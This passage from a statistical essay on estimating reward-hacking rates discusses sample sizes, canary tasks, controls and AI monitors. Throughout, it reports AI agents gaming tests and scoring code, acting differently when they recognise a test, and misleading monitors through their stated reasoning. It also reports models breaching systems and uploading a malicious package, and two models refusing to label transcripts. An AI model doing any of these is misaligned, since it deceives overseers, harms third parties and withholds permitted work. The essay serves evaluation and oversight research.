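The zero-event formula also applies to environments. If 1% of environments are hackable, the chance that a random sample of 50 includes none of them is 0.99^50, or about 60%. A 95% chance of including at least one requires a sample of 299. Somewhat fewer are needed if the sample is a large part of the run. For example, if 10 of the run's 1,000 environments are hackable, a sample of 258 is enough.

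A developer can include a hackable environment and still not see a hack. If the model exploits the loophole in 10% of episodes, the developer needs 29 episodes from that environment for a 95% chance of seeing at least one hack. With 25 episodes from each environment, the developer needs 322 environments instead of 299 for a 95% chance of seeing a hack somewhere.

Environments can also be correlated. Developers may generate hundreds of them from one template or score them with one library, so a flaw in the shared code affects them all. Sets of test prompts have the same weakness. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that common sets of harmful requests, including AdvBench, consist mainly of prompts with a highly repetitive structure. Kaur's bound of 0.57% from 520 clean AdvBench requests is therefore too optimistic for requests of a different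 kind. Researchers often shrink such sets, to as few as 40 prompts, and in many cases hardly document how they chose the prompts.

### How much hack rates differ between tasks

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents data-modelling tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. Each agent attempted 180 tasks with freshly generated data, but the tasks used only three kinds of shortcut. Agents hacked in 82.5% of attempts when they could look up a value by the identity of its source, in 72.5% when the test set contained near-copies of training rows, and in 16.3% when the data were pure noise, so that only fitting the public labels could beat chance.

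The pooled rate of 57.1% is the average of these three and describes none of them individually. It depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains. If half the tasks had been pure noise, the same behaviour would have produced a pooled rate of about 47%.

The published margin of error, 2.6 percentage points, is reasonable for these three kinds of task but far too small if applied to a fourth. A rough calculation from the three rates gives a correlation of about 0.44 between attempts at the same kind of task. With about 420 attempts per kind, the design effect is about 185, so the 1,258 attempts provide about as much information about a new kind of task as seven independent attempts would.

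An attempt also provides little evidence if the agent barely tried. Kimi K2.5, one of the seven agents, hacked in 20.8% of the 178 attempts that the judges assessed. It logged no experiments in 99 of those attempts, and it hacked in 46.8% of the other 79.

Clustering is weaker in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which covers four families of multi-step tasks. OpenAI's o3 hacked at rates of 7.5% on data pipelines, 10.2% on reconstructing files, 13.2% on searching logs and 14.5% on performance optimisation. With about 60 observations per family, chance alone could produce differences of this size. However, data pipelines had the lowest rate for all 11 models that hacked at all, so the difference is probably real. (The lowest rates in the benchmark deserve little weight. A family rate of 0.4%, as for DeepSeek-V3 on data pipelines, requires more than 220 observations, far more than the described design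 provides.)

The choice of unit also affects how much the benchmark can show when a model has zero hacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no hacks on the standard tasks, with a two-sided upper bound of 1.3%. The intervals count each separately scored step as one observation. A bound of 1.3% is consistent with 275 observations: six steps in each of 40 task instances, plus 35 longer chains of steps. If all six steps in an instance always had the same outcome, there would be only 75 independent observations and the bound would be 4.8%. On harder versions of the tasks, which had the same loopholes but required more honest work, the two models hacked at rates of 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither increase is significant by itself, but none of the 13 models hacked less on the harder versions.

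Hacking rates can vary much more between benchmarks than within one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* compares four leading models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, all four hacked between 78% and 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another set of programming tasks, none hacked more than 2% of 100 samples. A developer who tested one of these models only on EvilGenie and saw no hacks could have reported an upper bound of 3%, even though the same model hacked at least 78% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench. The models' ranking also changed between benchmarks. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and least often on ImpossibleBench.

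*EvilGenie* (2025) cites METR's 2025 count of 18 hacks in 789 attempts by GPT-5, or 2.3%. The attempts came from RE-Bench, a suite of demanding AI research tasks, and HCAST, a broader suite that includes software engineering and cybersecurity. The 18 hacks could be isolated incidents on many tasks, or they could all come from one task that the model attempted 18 times and hacked every time. These possibilities have different implications for a new task, and o3's behaviour on the fine-tuning script shows that the second is realistic. The choice of tasks is a major source of uncertainty in METR's other estimates too. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the length of task, in the time a human would need, that the model completes half the time. The 95% interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and much of that width came from resampling the set of tasks.

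Training can change hacking much more in some environments than in others. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, using eight settings that reward unwanted behaviour, such as logging an invalid sale to meet a quota. The rate of this behaviour rose by an average of 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones, so a developer who checked only the non-coding settings would have seen a much smaller change.

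Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that researchers should not pool reward-hacking rates from different kinds of test. They recommend that a report state its unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

### Variation between training runs

A claim about a training method, rather than one finished run, also has to account for variation between runs. Task order and sampled answers differ between two runs with the same settings but different random seeds, so the model may find a loophole in one run but not the other or, as in *SimHack*, take much longer to exploit it heavily in one run than in the other.

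For a claim about a training method, the independent unit is the run. If a method leads to widespread hacking in one run out of five, three runs will all be clean 51% of the time (0.8^3). At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the share of runs that end in hacking is 63% after three clean runs and 26% after ten. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 clean runs. Checking more episodes from the same runs does not lower these bounds. Few developers can afford to repeat a full-scale run even ten times, so most can make a strong claim only about the run they examined.

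### Several types of hack at once

If a report gives a separate bound for each type of hack, the chance that at least one bound is wrong grows with the number of types. Suppose a developer looks for 20 types in 299 episodes, and each type occurs in 1% of episodes, independently of the others. Each type has a 5% chance of not appearing, so there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that the report wrongly puts at least one type below 1%.

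The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of types. For 20 types, each bound must then have a confidence of 99.75% instead of 95%, and the number of clean episodes rises from 299 to

n = ln(0.0025) / ln(0.99) ≈ 597

This is twice as many episodes, not 20 times as many, because the developer can check each transcript for every type.

The correction matters when some types appear in the sample and the developer reports the others as absent. It is unnecessary if the developer makes a single claim, that every type is below 1%, and makes it only when no type appears. If even one type had a rate of 1% or more, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no type in 299 episodes.

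The Bonferroni correction also requires more episodes than necessary when types of hack occur together. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol, given no warning about hacking, opened the planted test files in 30 of 87 runs and the planted solution in 22. Only 30 runs contained at least one of these hacks, so every run that opened the solution had also opened the tests.

### Sampling plans for a fixed budget

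Suppose a developer can check 1,000 episodes from a run with many thousands of environments. As before, 1% of environments have a loophole, and the model exploits it in 10% of episodes there, so the overall hack rate is 0.1%. In the last plan below, the developer has identified a tenth of the environments as suspect, and these contain 80% of the loopholes. The bounds hold for any value of ρ.

| Plan | Chance of seeing a hack | 95% upper bound on the overall rate if none is seen |
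|---|---|---|
| 1,000 environments, 1 episode each | 63% | 0.30% |
| 100 environments, 10 episodes each | 48% | 3.0% |
| 40 environments, 25 episodes each | 31% | 7.2% |
| 20 environments, 50 episodes each | 18% | 13.9% |
| 500 suspect and 500 other environments, 1 episode each | 98% | 0.54% |

For a given number of episodes, spreading them over more environments raises the chance of finding a hack and lowers the bound on the overall hacking rate if none is found. Weighting the sample towards suspect environments is by far the best way to find a hack, but a clean result then gives a higher bound on the overall rate than an even spread would, because the other environments make up 90% of the run and receive only half the sample. If the developer's suspicions are uninformative and the loopholes are spread evenly, the weighted plan has the same 63% chance of finding a hack as the even one.

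The developer must reweight a weighted sample to estimate the overall rate. Suppose the developer finds four hacks among the 500 suspect environments and none among the other 500. The raw rate is 4 in 1,000, or 0.4%. But suspect environments make up a tenth of the run, so the correct estimate is 0.1 × 0.8% + 0.9 × 0%, or 0.08%. This method, called stratified sampling, works only if the developer divides the environments into groups before looking at the results and samples at random within each group.

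Experiments suggest which environments to suspect. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a combination of measures, including protecting the scoring code and removing stray files, reduced the average hack rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, so environments without such protection belong in the suspect group. Hacking also rose sharply in chains of five steps, the first length at which the agent had to produce something it could not check itself. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, agents tended to hack more on harder tasks.

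Checking many episodes from one environment is still useful when a developer knows or strongly suspects that the environment has a reward-hacking loophole and wants to know how often the model exploits it. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeatedly sampled answers to about 90 prompts to measure how often models gave unsafe or incoherent ones. Models with similar scores after a few answers per prompt could have substantially different failure rates under heavier sampling. Broadwater models the repeated answers as independent but warns that the intervals may be too narrow if the answers are not.

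More episodes per environment also make sense when each new environment is expensive to set up. If adding an environment costs as much as c extra episodes, the most precise estimate of the overall rate for a given budget comes from about

m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

episodes per environment. With ρ = 0.1 and a set-up cost equal to 100 episodes, that is 30 episodes each. But in an existing run the transcripts from every environment are already on disk, so c is close to zero and there is little reason to take more than one episode from each until the sample has reached them all.

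## Testing the trained model on canary and red-team sets

Developers use canary and red-team tasks to test claim C, that the trained model will rarely hack on new tasks. Canary tasks give the model an opportunity to cheat, and red-team tasks also add pressure to cheat, for instance through threats or goals that conflict with the rules.

### How developers build canary tasks

One option is to test the model on a task with no honest solution. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* tested four models on a simple sorting task in 24 scenarios that varied the threats, the difficulty and the instructions against cheating. When the task was impossible, the agents often hacked the tests, even if the prompt explicitly prohibited it. Any passing score on a truly impossible task is a hack, so the tester does not need a judge to read the transcript. But the score misses failed attempts, so the tester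 must also record which files the model opens or changes.

Another option is to keep the task solvable by honest means and add a shortcut, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* does by planting test and solution files. This is closer to ordinary work, because a model that ignores the shortcut can still succeed.

Developers can also expose the scoring code. In *EvilGenie*, the agent can read, edit and run the script that tests its program, along with the test cases. The benchmark holds back a random 30% of the original cases, up to ten, and does not tell the agent about them. An agent that hard-codes the visible answers will pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.

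An honest program with a bug can also pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones. Suppose a puzzle has 30 test cases, nine of them hidden, and an honest program has a 5% chance of failing each case. About 13% of such programs will pass all 21 visible tests and fail at least one hidden test (0.95^21 × (1 − 0.95^9)). A tester who relied on hidden tests alone would count these programs as hacks.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026) use logs to check whether an agent altered the calculation of its score or read data that it was supposed to be tested on. Their agents carry out machine-learning projects scored with a single number, and each episode starts in a fresh workspace that logs file changes and file access. Atinafu and Cohen first ran scripted attacks to test the set-up. Unscripted agents then tried to tamper with the scoring in about half of their runs.

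### What a clean result supports

The hack rate on new tasks is roughly the share of tasks with a reachable loophole multiplied by the share of those loopholes that the model exploits. Every task in a canary set has a loophole, so the tester can measure how often the model exploits one. If 299 independent canary trials show no hacking, the 95% upper bound on the exploit rate is 1%. If 1% of new tasks contain a similar loophole, the bound on the overall hack rate is 0.01%. Establishing that bound with ordinary tasks alone would take nearly 30,000 clean trials.

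This saving depends on how closely the canaries resemble the loopholes the model will encounter. Impossible tasks, for example, measure what a model does when honest work fails. If 5% of a user's tasks are too hard for the model, and it hacks 40% of those and no others, the user will see hacks in 2% of tasks. A model with a high hacking rate on impossible tasks can therefore have a low rate in ordinary use.

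*Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests, as an explanation for its results on harder tasks, that post-training suppresses hacking only while the model can still find an honest solution. If so, a clean result on easy canaries is weak evidence that the model won't hack on hard tasks.

Many test sets are also too small to support a strong claim about any one model. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models one attempt at each of 23 cybersecurity tasks under each of three prompts. Under the ordinary prompt, all but one of the models cheated, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions. The remaining model's 23 clean attempts put an upper bound of 12% on its cheating rate. It was also the best of 22 models, and if all of them had a true rate of 10%, about two would have a clean record by chance.

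A result also applies only to the prompt the tester used. The strictest prompt in this experiment, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, lowered the share of attempts that involved cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Cheating increased in four models, but this may be due to chance. With 23 attempts per prompt, a model with a true cheating rate of 10% under both prompts would show an increase about 40% of the time.

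MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports a similar comparison by METR. The hack rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended. If METR made 20 attempts with each prompt, the smallest number that fits both figures, the counts were 16 and 19. A difference that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The experiment gives no reason to think that such a request prevents hacking, but it also does not show that the request made hacking worse.

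### Calibrating the test on a known hacker

A clean result is informative only if a model that hacks would probably have failed the test. To check this, a developer can run the test on a model that is known to hack (a positive control) and count how often the test catches it. If the test catches the control in 10% of trials, the control has a 4.7% chance of passing 29 trials in a row (0.9^29). So if a new model passes 29 trials, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the test catches it less often than it catches the control. If the test catches the control in only 1% of trials, the developer needs 299 clean trials for the same confidence.

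The catch rate is itself an estimate. If the test catches the known hacker in 10 of 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 5.5%. A cautious developer would use that figure and require 53 clean trials instead of 29.

The best positive control is probably a saved checkpoint from an earlier run in which hacking became common. Without one, developers can prompt an ordinary model to misbehave. *AutoHoney*, from Google DeepMind, does this to test for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. It places tempting opportunities to scheme in four codebases in actual use and gives the models a conflicting goal through the system prompt, planted documentation or cues in the code. Even a goal as arbitrary as promoting mechanical pencils led to substantial scheming. The rate depended strongly on whether the model had a goal, how severely that goal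 was threatened, and how broad the model's task was.

A strongly prompted model may be much easier to catch than one that picked up a mild tendency to hack in training. If developers calibrate the test on the prompted model, they would then overestimate the catch rate and underestimate the number of trials needed. Scripted attacks like those of Atinafu and Cohen can confirm that the logging works, but they can't show how often a model would find and use the loophole.

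The catch rate is the rate at which the model exploits the loophole multiplied by the detector's sensitivity. If the known hacker exploits the loophole in 20% of trials and the detector flags half of those, the catch rate is 10%. A developer can measure the detector's sensitivity separately on transcripts that people have already labelled. METR's *MALT* (2025), made partly for this purpose, contains 103 transcripts of unprompted reward hacking and a large set of confirmed benign runs.

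### When acceptable models trip the test

A test with a high catch rate is useless if it flags acceptable models just as often. Suppose a test flags both a known hacker and acceptable models in 60% of trials, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous and careful models open the planted file while looking around. A clean trial, meaning one with no flag, is then equally likely from either model, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and any number of clean trials leaves the odds unchanged. If a test instead flags the hacker in only 10% of trials and acceptable models in 0.1%, 29 clean trials reduce the odds that the model is like the hacker by a factor of about 20.

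The developer therefore also needs a negative control, a model whose behaviour people have reviewed and found acceptable, to help set the pass mark. Suppose the test flags the known reward-hacking model in 10% of trials and the acceptable model in 1%. A rule that requires 29 clean trials gives the hacking model a 5% chance of passing, but fails the acceptable model a quarter of the time. A rule that allows up to two flags in 61 trials keeps the hacking model's chance at 5% and passes the acceptable model 98% of the time.

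### Gray Swan's comparison of 20 models

The testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a comparison of how often 20 models cheat. Each model's score is the share of its runs that involved cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%.

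The scores alone do not determine how many runs were behind them. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. If each of the 25 scenarios had one variant, there would be 125 runs per model and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. That fits GPT-6.2 Astra, which would have cheated once, but not the two Claude models at 4.1% or GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%, so the design must have been larger or less even.

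The effective sample size can be estimated from the published confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. At a rate of 4.1%, about 140 independent runs would give the same standard error, so the effective sample size is about 140, however many runs Gray Swan made. The table below assumes the same effective sample size for the other models.

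| Models compared | Gap in percentage points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) and Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%) | 14.5 | 3.9 |
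| Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 11.9 | 2.0 |

A gap of about two standard errors is significant if the reader chose the pair in advance. A reader who scans the whole ranking compares 190 pairs, so the Bonferroni correction requires a gap of about 3.7 standard errors. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Gemini 4 Hydrogen, but its place relative to GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain. The order of the bottom two models is also uncertain. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models is not quite significant even as a single planned comparison.

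The assumption of 140 effective runs may be too generous for some models. In the worst case for clustering, each model's effective sample size would be only 25, one for each scenario. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen would then shrink to 1.7 standard errors, while the 50-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 would still be 4.9 standard errors. But all the models faced the same scenarios, so comparing them scenario by scenario could detect smaller differences.

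Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than many definitions of reward hacking because it includes crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. In one case, an agent assigned to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

### Claude Mythos Preview on impossible tasks

According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of findings from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model hacked 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt against hacking, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

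All four rates are multiples of 1/40, so the smallest sample size that fits them is 40 trials for each model and prompt. With 40 trials, the counts without the special prompt would be 15 and 18. If the two models have the same true rate, the chance of a gap at least that large is 65% under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small counts. The 95% interval for the difference is from 29 percentage points in favour of Mythos Preview to 14 points in favour of Opus 4.6. A 7.5-point gap would be significant only with about 330 or more trials per model.

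With the prompt against hacking, 40 trials per model would give counts of 8 and 15. A gap that large would arise by chance 14% of the time, so it would not be significant either. The same percentages from 80 trials per model would be significant.

The evidence is stronger for impossible tasks in which the model operated a graphical interface. With a neutral prompt, Mythos Preview hacked in 13.3% of these trials, compared with 24.0% for Opus 4.6. With a prompt against hacking, the rates were 3.8% and 31.6%. The smallest samples that could produce the latter two rates are 1 hack in 26 trials and 6 in 19, and even with samples that small, a gap of that size would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The data therefore support the claim that Mythos Preview responds better than Opus 4.6 to a prompt against hacking on these tasks, but they give much less support to the claim that it hacks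 less on coding problems when the prompt doesn't forbid it.

### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a case where it apparently does not. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a honeypot, which is a canary task with a tempting shortcut. When peralice added a line at the start of the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

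About 31 attempts per condition give 80% power to detect a fall from 34% to 7%. Showing that Fable 5.2 reacted more strongly than Fable 5.1 takes about 120 attempts for each model and prompt, because it means comparing two changes, each with its own sampling error.

peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. Measurements were expensive, so peralice tested only the most revealing of several prompt changes from an earlier study, and a typical change may have a smaller effect. The added line was much more explicit than the clues in an ordinary test, and it may have worked partly as an instruction to behave well rather than by revealing that someone was watching. After a reader's comment, peralice withdrew the original title, which had called the model paranoid.

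Other results in the same post also suggest that honeypots underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats. On peralice's own benchmark, which was still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, nearly all of it in two environments, while Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time. The two models tied on Gray Swan's scenarios. On a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task with an unintended scoring flaw, Fable 5.2 cheated by doing work outside the part of the program that the benchmark measured and by tuning its solution to the evaluation data. The post's tentative conclusion was that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

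OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said it had decided not to publish full results from a set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 for blackmail and other extreme behaviour. The model had often stated that it was in a test, and the set contained many variants of only three scenarios.

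Anthropic has also looked for signs of test awareness inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored the findings. The judge connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

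A clean result is weaker evidence the more often the model recognises canary trials as tests. Suppose a model recognises 43% of the trials and never hacks in those. Only about 170 of 299 clean trials are then informative, and the upper bound on the hack rate in unrecognised situations rises from 1.0% to 1.7%. This modest increase assumes that recognition is unrelated to whether the model would otherwise have hacked. If the model recognises precisely the trials where it would have hacked, the clean result contains no information about its behaviour elsewhere. *AutoHoney* provides some evidence that awareness of a test usually reduces scheming, although some models schemed despite recognising the test.

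### Incidents that pre-release tests did not predict

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a secret string on a target machine. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic describes the models' behaviour as reckless and their reasoning as biased. The behaviour is closely related to reward hacking because the models pursued a task's goal by means its designers did not intend.

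Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts and acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise with some signs that it was simulated, some signs that it was real, and no intended solution within its scope.

When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. At that rate, two trials would have had a 96% chance of revealing the behaviour before release. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did the same in about 30% of attempts, so nine trials would give the same chance of revealing it. These rates may not carry over to real systems. The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in the replication.

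Two trials of the right kind would therefore have been more informative than any number of trials on the tasks Anthropic used. A larger test set reduces sampling error, the chance variation between sets of trials, but not the difference between the test and the situation the claim is about. Suppose Fable 5.2's true rate on some class of tasks is 34%, but the test is recognizable as a test and so measures 7%. Then 30 trials will give about 7% plus or minus 9 percentage points. With 3,000 trials, the margin falls to about 0.9 points, which makes the developer more confident in the wrong estimate.

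Adding more kinds of task helps if they include the kind that matters. But testers can't draw a random sample of the situations a model will encounter, because nobody has a list of them all. Anthropic calls it an open research problem to build tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in use.

The incidents also support using canaries. Impossible tasks occur by accident, so they are less artificial than they may look. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and triggered a security alert. High rates of cheating on impossible canaries would have given a developer some warning of this sort of behaviour.

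A failed canary test is also easier to interpret than a clean one. If a model exploits a planted loophole, the developer knows that it can and sometimes will do so, though the rate in ordinary use remains unknown. A canary set for that type of hack can then show whether a later version of the model has the same problem. Anthropic has added a version of the misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests for this purpose.

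Some developers are also trying to make canaries harder to recognise. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark tasks private so they do not enter training data. Anthropic has built Siren, which places agents in realistic simulations designed to tempt them, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026).

Canary tests are also small enough to repeat. With the rule that allows two flags in 61 trials, a developer could test 20 checkpoints with 1,220 episodes, about 2% as many as in the 51,200-episode run.

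## Searching training transcripts with imperfect detectors

Claims A and B concern the training run itself, so they depend on its transcripts rather than on canary and red-team tests, which provide evidence about new tasks. A long run produces far more transcripts than people can read, so developers search them with AI models, which miss some hacks and flag some honest episodes.

### How missed hacks weaken a clean search

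Suppose a detector has sensitivity s and never raises a false alarm. If the hack rate is p, it flags a random episode with probability p × s. The chance of no flags in n random transcripts is (1 − ps)^n, and setting this to 5% gives the upper bound

p = [1 − 0.05^(1/n)] / s ≈ 3/(n·s)

If a detector flags none of n transcripts and has sensitivity s (the share of reward-hacking transcripts it catches), the upper bound on the rate of reward hacking is about the same as if a perfect detector had flagged none of n × s transcripts. For 5,000 transcripts with none flagged, the 95% upper bound is 0.06% with a perfect detector, 0.12% with a sensitivity of 50% and 0.6% with a sensitivity of 10%.

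A developer can compensate for low sensitivity with a larger sample, but only up to the number of transcripts in the run. Reading all 51,200 transcripts of the run described earlier eliminates sampling error, but a detector with sensitivity s still misses each hack with probability 1 − s, and all of k hacks with probability (1 − s)^k. At 50% sensitivity, a clean search of the whole run rules out five or more hacks at 95% confidence, since 0.5^5 is about 3%. At 10% sensitivity, it rules out only 29 or more. The detector needs a sensitivity of at least 95% to support claim A, that the run contained no hacks, at 95% confidence.

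These calculations assume that the detector misses hacks independently. In practice, sensitivity is an average over different kinds of hack. A detector with an average sensitivity of 87% might catch every hack of most kinds and none of another kind. A clean search of the whole run would then provide no information about whether it contained hacks of that kind. Running the same detector again would not help much, and a second detector helps only if it catches hacks that the first one misses.

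METR (2025) gives an example of a monitor missing a reward hack. An agent that had to speed up a piece of code altered the clock so that the scoring script measured a thousandth of the true time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0, with a statement that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

### Measured accuracy

*EvilGenie* compared three detectors (a language model judge, held-out tests, and a check for edited test files) with each other and with human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added very little. But a detector's sensitivity will usually be lower on cases that people find hard to classify.

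METR tested monitors on the manually reviewed part of MALT, its collection of labelled agent transcripts. The best monitor, based on GPT-5, caught 87% of reward hacks and wrongly flagged 5% of benign transcripts. If METR calculated the 87% from all 103 unprompted hacks in the collection, its 95% interval is about 79% to 93%.

A developer who uses this detector should allow for uncertainty in both the sensitivity and the sample. A simple way is to split the 5% error equally between them. Using the lower end of the two-sided interval, 79%, as the sensitivity accounts for 2.5%, and using a zero-event bound of about 3.7/n accounts for the other 2.5%. After 5,000 clean transcripts, the upper bound on the hack rate is then 3.7/(5,000 × 0.79), or 0.094%. It would be 0.069% if the sensitivity were known to be exactly 87%.

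*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran METR's tests with GPT-5 and several newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacks. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news item that appears to describe the same study, reports that GPT-5 caught 98%, compared with 87% in METR's tests. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the two studies may have used different parts of MALT, since METR has made only about two thirds of the transcripts public. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. A developer whose detector refuses some transcripts must count them as unread.

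Accuracy also varies with the source of the transcripts. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 labelled answers and transcripts from six public datasets. The best models classified about 93% correctly. But for the four strongest models tested on all six datasets, sensitivity was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two datasets of agents using tools over many steps, one of which was MALT. The datasets differ in many other ways, including the kinds of hack and how people labelled them, so the number of steps may not be the cause. Even so, a developer who assumes a sensitivity of 90% based on short answers might be using a detector that catches only about 63% of hacks in agent transcripts.

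The same four models classified 98% to 100% of cases correctly when the hack tampered with the reward code, but only 54% to 72% when it interfered with the surrounding system, such as by changing a timeout. The second range comes from at most 43 examples. Quan and colleagues also left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and agents now produce much longer ones. According to Hall and Thompson, METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face covered about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and cost roughly $400,000 in model use.

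The reasoning in a transcript can also mislead detectors. METR found in that investigation that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. Anthropic tested one of its own monitors on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

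In the experiments by Quan and colleagues, removing the reasoning made one model a better detector and another a worse one. METR found that removing it made little difference for detecting reward hacking. A developer can run the detector both with and without the reasoning and review anything that either version flags, though this produces more false alarms.

### False alarms when hacks are rare

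A false-positive rate of 5% sounds low, but in a run with few hacks, nearly all the flags will be false. The share of flagged transcripts that really contain a hack is the positive predictive value. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula:

PPV = s·p / [s·p + f·(1 − p)]

Here f is the false-positive rate. If 51 of 51,200 episodes contain a hack, a detector with a sensitivity of 87% will flag about 44 of them. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it will also flag about 2,557 honest episodes, so only 1.7% of the flagged episodes contain a hack, and a reviewer has to read about 59 flagged transcripts to find one. METR chose the 5% rate because its staff could review that many false alarms in an evaluation. The same rate would produce about 40 false alarms in the 789 GPT-5 attempts mentioned earlier, and about half a million in a run of ten million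 episodes.

OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. This ratio depends on how common hacks are. A detector with 98% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would produce it if about 3.3% of transcripts contained a hack. At a hack rate of 0.1%, the same detector would raise about 51 false alarms for each catch.

Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the suspicion score needed to flag a transcript, but the detector then misses more hacks. If 0.1% of transcripts contain hacks, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.1% for half the flagged transcripts to contain one. The six detectors that Quan and colleagues tested had false-positive rates between 2% and 35% at the standard threshold. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% is also hard, because it requires testing the detector on about 3,000 confirmed clean transcripts without a false alarm.

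A published claim of no reward hacking usually means that someone reviewed the detector's flags and dismissed them all. The sensitivity of the whole search is the detector's sensitivity multiplied by the share of flagged hacks that the reviewer recognises. If the detector catches 87% of hacks and the reviewer confirms 80% of those, the search catches about 70%. A reviewer who has just dismissed fifty false alarms may well dismiss the next flag too quickly.

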